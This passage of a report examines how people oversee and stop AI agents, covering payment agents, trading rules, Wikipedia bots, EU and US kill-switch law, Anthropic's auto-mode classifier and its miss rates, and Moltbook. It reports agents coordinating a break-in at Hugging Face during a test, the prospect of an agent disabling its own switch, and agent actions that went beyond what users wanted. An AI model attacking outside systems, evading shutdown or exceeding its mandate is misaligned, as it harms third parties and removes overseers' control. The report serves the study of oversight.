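Stopping the agent may still leave the payment in progress, because once the agent has sent the instruction, the bank's software carries it out whether or not the agent is running. A dashboard that shows no agent activity can therefore be misleading. Gulf News gives a similar example and says that the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, complete or still possible to stop.

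The order may also have to change. If payments go out at half past four, the overseer should probably call the bank before she looks for other copies of the agent. She also needs her own login at the bank, because if only the agent's account can cancel its payments, the second step makes the fourth impossible. And she needs a list, written beforehand, of the systems the agent can reach. Cybersecurity agencies make a related point in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance for governments and industry that counts integrations and downstream use among the sources of risk.

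If staff switch the agent back on before checking unfinished transactions, it may repeat the mistake or pay the real supplier twice. Gulf News advises agreeing in advance who may stop the agent and who may approve a restart, since the technical staff who know how to disconnect it are not the people who know what the interruption will affect.

An organisation can rehearse all this. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, which tests whether an agent ordered to stop has lost its access to systems and ceased all activity. The model's reply that it has stopped is weak evidence, because the harness may still be carrying out tool calls. For the invoice agent, a tester could queue a harmless payment, order the agent to stop, and then try the old credentials, watch the network and check whether the payment arrives.

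The drill has to include agents that work together, because one agent may have passed a task to another before it stopped. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack although they were meant to work separately. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a strict condition, under which agents get no access to systems until they have passed the drill. But passing in a test environment cannot guarantee the same result after somebody connects a new tool, so an organisation would have to repeat the drill whenever the connections change.

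### Wikipedia's bots

Organisations have been controlling scripted bots for much longer than AI agents. Bots have edited articles on the English-language Wikipedia for more than twenty years, and volunteers there run a system that contains most of the measures above. Under the site's bot policy, an operator describes the proposed task in a public request, and other editors can comment. Experienced volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group then decide whether to approve it, usually after a trial with a limited number of edits. Approval covers only that task. The bot edits from its own account, and the policy suggests about one edit every ten seconds for work that is not urgent.

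If a bot misbehaves on Wikipedia, an administrator can block its account. The script may continue to run on its operator's computer, but Wikipedia rejects its edits. The administrator therefore doesn't need access to that computer or the operator's cooperation. Some operators also make their bots check a particular page before each edit, so that other editors can stop the bots by changing that page.

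A bot's edits are unusually easy to reverse because the site keeps earlier versions of every article. An editor can restore the previous text, and the bot's operator is responsible for repairing the damage promptly. A company could use the same approval, separate account and block for software that makes payments, but no one can undo a bank transfer by restoring an earlier version.

### Automated traders

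Share-trading bots work faster than Wikipedia's, and their mistakes can cost far more. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give it to their customers. The broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size is outside set bounds. They must also reject apparent duplicates, a check missing from the invoice script that paid the same bill twice.

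In general, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer cannot loosen its own limits. The broker must also send reports of completed trades to its surveillance staff immediately, review the controls regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, whose software malfunctioned in 2012.

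The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, add an explicit requirement for a kill function. A trading firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, because otherwise it would have to stop all its programs to stop a faulty one. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

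Other requirements apply before anyone intervenes. The firm must set maximum values and volumes for orders and a maximum number of messages to the venue. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event that caused them. A person may still take much longer to understand an alert, so oversight depends heavily on limits that work automatically.

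The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders. If the program has already bought the wrong shares, the firm owns them and has to sell them or ask the venue to cancel the trade. Trading firms therefore face the same problem as the overseer calling the bank, even after years of detailed regulation.

### What agent makers document

Companies that buy an AI agent depend on the controls its maker provides. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about thirty prominent agents. They found at least four that act autonomously but have no documented way for the user to stop them. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, even if the problem was a single bad payment.

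Twelve of the thirty agents offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users who reached a usage limit. For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers could see a record of each run. The agents may have had undocumented features, and makers may have added controls since. But an overseer will probably not find an undocumented stop function in an emergency.

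### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these measures for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

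As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
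- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

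These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect in July. An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator would have no duty under Article 14.

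### Green's objection

The list in Article 14 describes a very able overseer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they assume, without support from research, that people can judge an algorithm's advice well and correct its errors. People often follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

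Green also argues that the policies do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and reassure the public that an official checks every decision. If the official misses an error, she takes the blame instead of the people who chose the algorithm.

His alternative is institutional oversight in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then be able to review this justification, and a democratic process must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. If the evidence shows that officials cannot catch the algorithm's errors, the agency cannot solve the problem by adding another official.

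Green wrote about algorithms that advise officials, and a company buying an invoice agent has no comparable public to consult. Green's demand for evidence is easier to apply to a company. Before relying on an overseer's approval, an operator could plant forged invoices among real ones and measure how many she catches. Wikipedia already requires something similar to Green's proposal. A bot's operator has to justify its task publicly and run a trial before the bot can work freely.

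Defenders of Article 14 could reply that it requires the provider to make oversight possible and explicitly mentions automation bias. But knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it, and Article 14 itself sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Green's objection seems strongest against policies that only assign a person to oversee the software. It is much weaker against a payment limit, which works even if the overseer does her job badly.

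### Kill-switch proposals in the United States

American lawmakers have focused on shutting down the most powerful AI systems as a last resort. In July 2026, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it on a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu argues in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) that AI companies have no legal obligation to keep such a mechanism, while their systems are beginning to carry out transactions and resist intervention.

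The bill covers few companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

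The bill might not apply to the event that prompted it. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test that included an unreleased model. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would cover such a case. A court might decide that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a test, but the drafters could settle the matter by adding a sentence.

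The broader Frontier Act, also before Congress, would have licensed outside organisations audit AI developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN also describes the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop guidelines for finding agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. This bill may be more useful to an ordinary operator, because an organisation needs an inventory of its agents before it can shut any of them down.

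In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. In September 2026, he ordered state officials and outside experts to study whether a kill switch would be technically feasible and effective, with ongoing independent checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order did not itself require a kill switch, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

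The resulting report, dated 16 November, recommends giving the state the power to halt a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the procedure. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed.

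CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the kill switch as a backstop if a company refuses to contain its own system, and adds that large developers would have to show they can shut down their models. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists independent testing throughout a model's training and use among the other recommendations. The recommendations are not binding unless the state legislature, which returns in December 2026, passes them into law.

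### Whether a kill switch for AI is feasible

Supporters start from the principle that "you should be able to turn something off," as the analyst Ray Wang says in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, although he adds that this is not easy to do. A pause would stop further damage and give engineers time to find out what went wrong. Moran presents the bill as a way for people to keep control of a technology he thinks should continue to advance.

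Jason Rebholz, co-founder of Evoke Security, calls a universal off switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. People use a vast range of models and agents, and no single organisation controls them all. Rebholz proposes that each organisation control its own agents and defend itself against everyone else's. His company sells tools for observing agents, so he has a commercial interest in this proposal, but the difficulty he describes is real. IT Brew adds that a shutdown could disrupt critical services, that nobody has settled whether the vendor or the customer should trigger it, and that an agent able to escape its limits might also disable the switch.

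The seriousness of these problems depends on what someone wants to stop. An operator can stop its own invoice agent with the five steps above, if it has prepared them. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse all requests to it, which would stop every agent that depends on that service, including those doing useful work in hospitals or banks. Neither can stop a copy of a model that somebody else has downloaded and is running. Gulf News says any promise of a shutdown should explain its limits. The AI Kill Switch Act relies mainly on developers being able to shut down their own services, so Rebholz's comparison with the whole internet does not refute it, but the bill would not protect against independent copies.

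The NCSC's warning about sandboxes makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that an agent might disable its own switch. The usual answer is to put the controls in systems the agent cannot change, as Wikipedia does when it blocks an account. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends sending an agent's tool calls through a gateway that checks for sudden bursts of activity or repeated refusals, and giving the agent credentials that expire. If the invoice agent's access expires after an hour unless a person renews it, the agent can lose access even when nobody has noticed a problem, although any payments it sent before then would still go through.

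## What usage records show

Records of deployed bots show which requests people approved, when they interrupted, and how long they left the software to work alone. An operator's settings describe only how she means to control a bot. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy covers millions of interactions with agents that run on the company's models.

### Two sets of records

Anthropic used two sources. One was Claude Code, its own programming agent. Because the company makes the whole product, it can follow a session from the first request to the last tool call, but nearly all of that work is software engineering. The other was its public interface, through which thousands of customers connect their own agents to Claude models. That traffic covers more kinds of work, but requests arrive one at a time and Anthropic cannot reliably join them into sessions. It therefore drew a random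 sample of 998,481 tool calls and examined each one separately, along with the accompanying instructions and conversation.

Privacy rules kept staff from reading this material, so a Claude model classified it. The model scored each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, giving higher autonomy scores when the agent seemed to be operating independently rather than following explicit instructions. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, and uses the scores to compare actions rather than as exact measurements.

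The company was studying its own product and used its own model to classify the records. This affects the results on whether a tool call "has a human in the loop", which the model estimated, more than those on interruptions and session length, which software can log directly.

### How long agents work alone

For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects that it fell because the number of users doubled in the following weeks and because people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

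Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn. But it points out that turn length rose smoothly, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. It also reports that between August and December, its own staff's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

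The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella push a similar narrative. All of these companies would benefit if customers believed it. The timings don't establish it either, because an agent that stops after two minutes may have had only two minutes of work to do.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, but users could switch on full auto-approve, which let the agent act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

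Interruptions increased too. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check each action beforehand (in the loop) and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong (on the loop).

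That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Some may always have disliked the default setting and only later changed it. The data also cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was a heavy user and may have been bolder than other users from the start.

Not every interruption is a correction. When Claude sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If these proportions hold for experienced users, who interrupt about 9 turns in a hundred, they stop the agent to correct or inform it in roughly three turns in a hundred (0.32 × 9).

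Claude Code also paused to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it sought approval or confirmation. Anthropic counts these pauses as a form of oversight but acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The pauses depend on the model recognising its own uncertainty, so they will not help an overseer when the model is confidently wrong.

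### Being in a position to intervene

Anthropic argues from these patterns that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" rather than approving every action. It advises lawmakers against requiring a person to approve each step, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in this advice because it sells agents that are more useful with fewer interruptions. The argument is still worth taking seriously, because constant approval has drawbacks and a person can control some systems without supervising them live.

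Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an overseer, usage logs are good evidence of causal power, the ability to make a difference, but much weaker evidence of epistemic access, which is knowing enough to use that power. Suppose two programmers both switch on auto-approve and let the agent run for half an hour without interrupting it. One reads the changes as they appear and is satisfied with them, while the other is in a meeting. Their logs look the same, and both could have pressed the interrupt key, but only the first would have known when to press it.

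An actual interruption is better evidence, since the user has at least noticed something. But the records omit errors that nobody noticed, so they can't show what proportion of errors users caught. This style of oversight may also look more effective in software than it would in other fields. Anthropic observes that a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it.

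### Safeguards, people and irreversible actions

The sample from the public interface covers more than programming, although software engineering made up nearly half of it. Anthropic reports that 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human seemed to be in the loop in some way for 73 per cent of the calls. Most actions scored low for risk, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible.

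Anthropic uses "in the loop" in a broad sense here. When Anthropic checked the model's work by hand, the model was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, an agent may be sorting customer messages, which contain human words, without any human directing it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. The estimates can also miss human involvement, because a customer may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

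People were also less involved in harder work. The model classified 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes harder as the number of steps grows. That may well be true, but people were still less involved where a mistake would be harder to spot.

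In a sample of this size, the 0.8 per cent of actions that were irreversible comes to about 8,000. If they were spread evenly, an agent would take one in every 125 tool calls, and a single long task can include hundreds of calls. They are certainly not spread evenly, and some were probably tests. Anthropic cannot tell whether a trade that an agent orders really happens. The count also includes irreversible actions regardless of how much they matter, so an email to one customer counts the same as the deletion of a company's only backup.

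### What a 93 per cent approval rate means

People who keep approval prompts switched on grant 93 per cent of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The article describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The 93 per cent approval rate is not enough to establish that users approve requests without reading them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user might refuse those ten and sixty harmless ones she does not want, while a careless user might refuse seventy at random and, on average, stop fewer than one of the dangerous ones. Both would have approved 93 per cent. The rate alone would prove a failure of oversight only if more than 7 per cent of the requests deserved refusal, and Anthropic does not report how many did.

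Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a higher figure of 97 per cent. Neither post specifies which users or weeks it covers, so the difference need not mean that people became less careful. The newer post also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presents for approval. They are evidently willing to say no, and Anthropic infers that many approve the individual requests by reflex. But users can also disagree with a plan over taste and priorities, and once they have accepted it, they have good reason to accept the commands that carry it out.

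Many requests never reach the user. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The 97 per cent approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people had not already switched off. These settings are probably stronger evidence of a lack of review than the approval rate is, because a person who has told the software to stop asking is certainly not reviewing each command.

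### A model in the approver's place

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second model does the approving. An action goes through up to three filters:

1. The harness lets through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with any that the user's narrower rules already allow. Auto mode suspends the very broad rules.
2. It also lets through changes to files inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later.
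3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block the action. This covers shell commands, requests to websites and work handed to other agents.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that decision is to block, it reviews the same material with explicit reasoning. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway the decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where an outsider may have planted instructions.

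After a block, the agent is supposed to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the human goes back to approving actions. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the process ends instead.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error counted | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
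| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes the tool bearable to use but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent figure represents about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not obviously permit overwriting the project's history. According to Anthropic's post, auto mode is better than having no checks, but it is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it does not replace careful review of important infrastructure.

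Later evidence made the company more confident in auto mode. In its own experiment, human testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown, while auto mode blocked most. The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The comparison favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work. It also covers only flagged sessions, so it does not give the rate of harm among all sessions in either mode.

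Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps. A user who accepts the default is on the loop, and a model now decides on each risky action using general rules that Anthropic wrote. She can still add her own rules, and some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, stay blocked until she leaves auto mode or runs the command herself. Her control now depends more on what she sets up beforehand than on what she notices during the work.

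### The time it takes to manage agents

Anthropic's employees still supervise agents, even with fewer prompts. *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, which the company published in October 2026, draws on internal records, staff surveys and 17 interviews. Agents began to work more hours than humans in March. By August, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in research.

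An employee who did nothing but watch her agents would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work at a ratio of six to one, and about three minutes at 19 to one. In practice she would have less, because she also has meetings, and the median time in meetings had risen by 20 per cent.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If the agent hours include this waiting, the agents worked for only about 1.2 hours per human hour, and the burden is much lighter than the ratio of agent hours to human hours suggests. A waiting agent does no harm, but it may be waiting either because the user is studying its last result or because she has forgotten about it.

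The share of interactive sessions used for setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. These figures measure sessions, not working time. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) adds that in an April survey 20 per cent of staff said their work had shifted from doing tasks to "managing Claudes". In NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*, one engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

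Few workplaces resemble Anthropic, which makes the agents, and according to the report, much of what it does would not transfer to the wider economy. It is still informative as an example of the upper end of current practice. Even there, people have become the scarce resource, and they are spreading their attention over more and more running software.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

Anthropic knew that a person had started each Claude Code session, but it was hard to tell what people were doing on Moltbook, a discussion site only for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents there had apparently founded a religion, published manifestos against humanity and begun inventing a secret language. Commentators took this as a sign that machines were organising themselves.

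Researchers at the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the database linked some 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents per account. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could also post directly under any agent's name. A post might therefore come from an agent following its schedule, an agent whose owner had just told it what to write, or a person typing.

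Li tried to separate these cases by timing. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a freely available harness with a timer called a heartbeat, which typically wakes an agent every four hours or more to look at the site and decide whether to post. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who prompts it at odd moments will disturb the pattern. Li measured the disturbance with the coefficient of variation:

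coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily. Here are two agents that each leave five gaps between posts:

| Gaps (hours) | Mean gap | Squared distances from the mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
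|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 (average 0.4) | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.5, 1, 9, 0.5, 9 | 4 | 12.25, 9, 25, 12.25, 25 (average 16.7) | 4.09 | 1.02 |

Both post equally often over the period, but only the first posts at regular intervals. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the middle range undecided. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts over fourteen days, 15.3 per cent came out as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear. About 46,000 other accounts had posted too little to classify.

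Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including the religion and the manifestos, to the accounts that first raised them. None began with a clearly regular account, and Li concludes that people drove most of the spectacle.

### Objections to the timing method

Irregular timing does not prove that a person wrote anything. An agent might post every four hours until its owner shuts her laptop for the weekend. Gaps of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 48 hours give a coefficient of variation of 1.4, well inside the "human-influenced" range, even though the owner did nothing except close the laptop. Moltbook was also offline for about 44 hours in the middle of the study. Unless the calculation excludes that gap, it would similarly raise the coefficient for any agent that posted before and after the outage.

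An agent that wakes on schedule can also post irregularly if it doesn't post on every visit. If it posts on a fraction p of its visits, independently each time, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its visits would score about 0.71 and count as unclear. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. The method therefore probably undercounts agents working alone.

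Regular timing does not prove that an agent is acting independently either, because an owner can write the instructions for every scheduled post. Li accepts that somebody could have an agent advertise a product without disturbing its heartbeat. Li also compared the timing classes with two other possible signs of human influence (promotional or task-like wording, and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts), and neither matched. Li takes this to mean that the signs capture different aspects of influence. It could equally mean that the timing classes do not measure human influence very well.

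The main support for the method therefore comes from the shutdown. When the site returned on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login, so each owner had to log their agent back in. Li found that 87.7 per cent of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall, and argues that agents controlled by people came back first. But the order of return shows which owners were paying attention, and those owners did not necessarily write their agents' posts.

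The paper also contradicts itself about the restart. Another passage explains a high share of regular accounts from 3 to 6 February by saying that heartbeat agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before their owners did.

In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) examines 290,251 Moltbook posts with sub-second timestamps and presents three agents whose machine signatures, she argues, rule out a human puppeteer. Three selected cases can show that some agents wrote for themselves, but not how many did. Her findings are compatible with Li's, since Li also classes a minority of accounts as autonomous.

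Even a perfect separation would not fully settle the question of control. An "autonomous" account may be doing exactly what its owner set it up to do, and an owner who dictates one post may never read the replies or know what her other 87 agents are writing. The clearest sign of deliberate direction on the site came from four accounts that behaved more like a script. They produced about a third of all comments, almost entirely on one day, and when they commented on the same post, the median interval between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that a single operator ran them, though the wording varies enough that there could have been several.

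### Wikipedia's bots and their reverts

Authorship is easier to determine in Wikipedia's records, because each approved bot edits from its own account. Interactions between its scripted bots still proved easy to misread.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) examined every edit in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. It counted reverts, edits that undo an earlier one, and treated systematic reverting as a sign of conflict. By that measure, bots designed to help Wikipedia were in conflict with one another, though nobody had intended it. If so, the approval system had a gap. Editors could examine each bot's task and find nothing wrong, yet two bots could still end up reverting each other endlessly, which neither operator had chosen.

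The finding depends on what a revert means. Suppose editors rename an article, and a bot updates a link to the new title. A year later they change the name back, and a second bot restores the old link. The database now records one bot undoing another's work, although both bots correctly followed the editors' decisions.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) repeated the analysis and added two measures that help separate conflict from maintenance. The measures were how long a bot's edit stood before another bot reverted it and how often the same two bots reverted each other on the same page. Bots in conflict should revert each other quickly and repeatedly, whereas a single revert after many months looks like maintenance. Both measures gave strong evidence that a large proportion of the reverts were probably not conflict.

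To find out what those reverts were, the researchers then sorted them by edit summary, the short comment attached to each edit. When an operator has a bot include its task in the summary, other people can tell conflict from routine maintenance, which they could not do from a count of reverts.

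## What overseers and organisations report

A usage log can record that a programmer approved a command, but not whether she read it, trusted the sandbox or was in a hurry. Researchers have to ask people about this, and two groups have recently interviewed people who use programming agents at work. Several companies have also surveyed executives about the agents in their organisations.

### Four forms of oversight work

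Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All but one used agents at least several times a week, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers recruited 12 of them from Microsoft, their own employer, because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The participants were expert users at well-funded companies, and the researchers expect other people to find oversight harder.

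The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work. The answers covered four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result later.

Some developers set limits for the agent before giving it any task. One engineering manager keeps a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another developer maintains a file of standing instructions that explains the project to the agent, and he considers it his most important asset. Others keep the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked. The researchers think this was partly because these developers relied on the prompt for each task rather than on standing instructions. One had few settings to choose because another team had set up the agent for him.

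In joint planning, the developer has the agent draft a plan, questions the draft and divides the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer writes the core of the code himself when the agent's plan doesn't get to the point. Another learned to plan after an agent left alone on a project made an important technical decision in one part and, hours later, made another that conflicted with it.

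It is hard to know how much to spell out for an agent. One developer imagined asking for a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent might only add T to the route, whereas an experienced programmer would realise the program also needs a setting for how long to stop there.

The developers rarely monitored the agent live. Most never made a point of looking at its displayed reasoning, and those who did only glanced at it. The researchers suspect that the tasks were too short to be worth watching, since an agent often finished within a minute. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through worked badly. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

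Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One reads and approves every line of code that will go into a larger system, because colleagues make decisions that depend on him knowing how it works. Another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that she only needs for a demonstration. Review is slow because the developer didn't write the code. The second developer once spent a long time working out how to change a font size. If a reviewer asks the agent to fix something, she has to review everything again, because the agent may have changed other parts too.

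Dhanorkar and colleagues accept that some of the preparation looks more like good engineering than oversight. Sterz and colleagues, who exclude engineering decisions from oversight, would probably not count the deny list. But the developers described such measures as ways to prevent mistakes they had seen before, and a deny list works even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

### Shortcuts in later review

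Reading everything an agent produces would use up much of the time it saves, so the developers took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. One developer checked the plan and the final result and said he didn't care what happened in between.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and explanations for anything odd.
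- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit".

Each shortcut can fail in a way the developer won't notice. An agent can depart from its plan. A test catches only the mistakes its author thought of, and sometimes the agent wrote the test. In the trip example, a test that checks whether the route passes through T would accept the inflexible program. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the customer wanted. Those conditions are hard to meet, and meeting them is a kind of review.

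Another developer gives the same prompt to two agents and is more confident when they agree. If each is wrong one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). But models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

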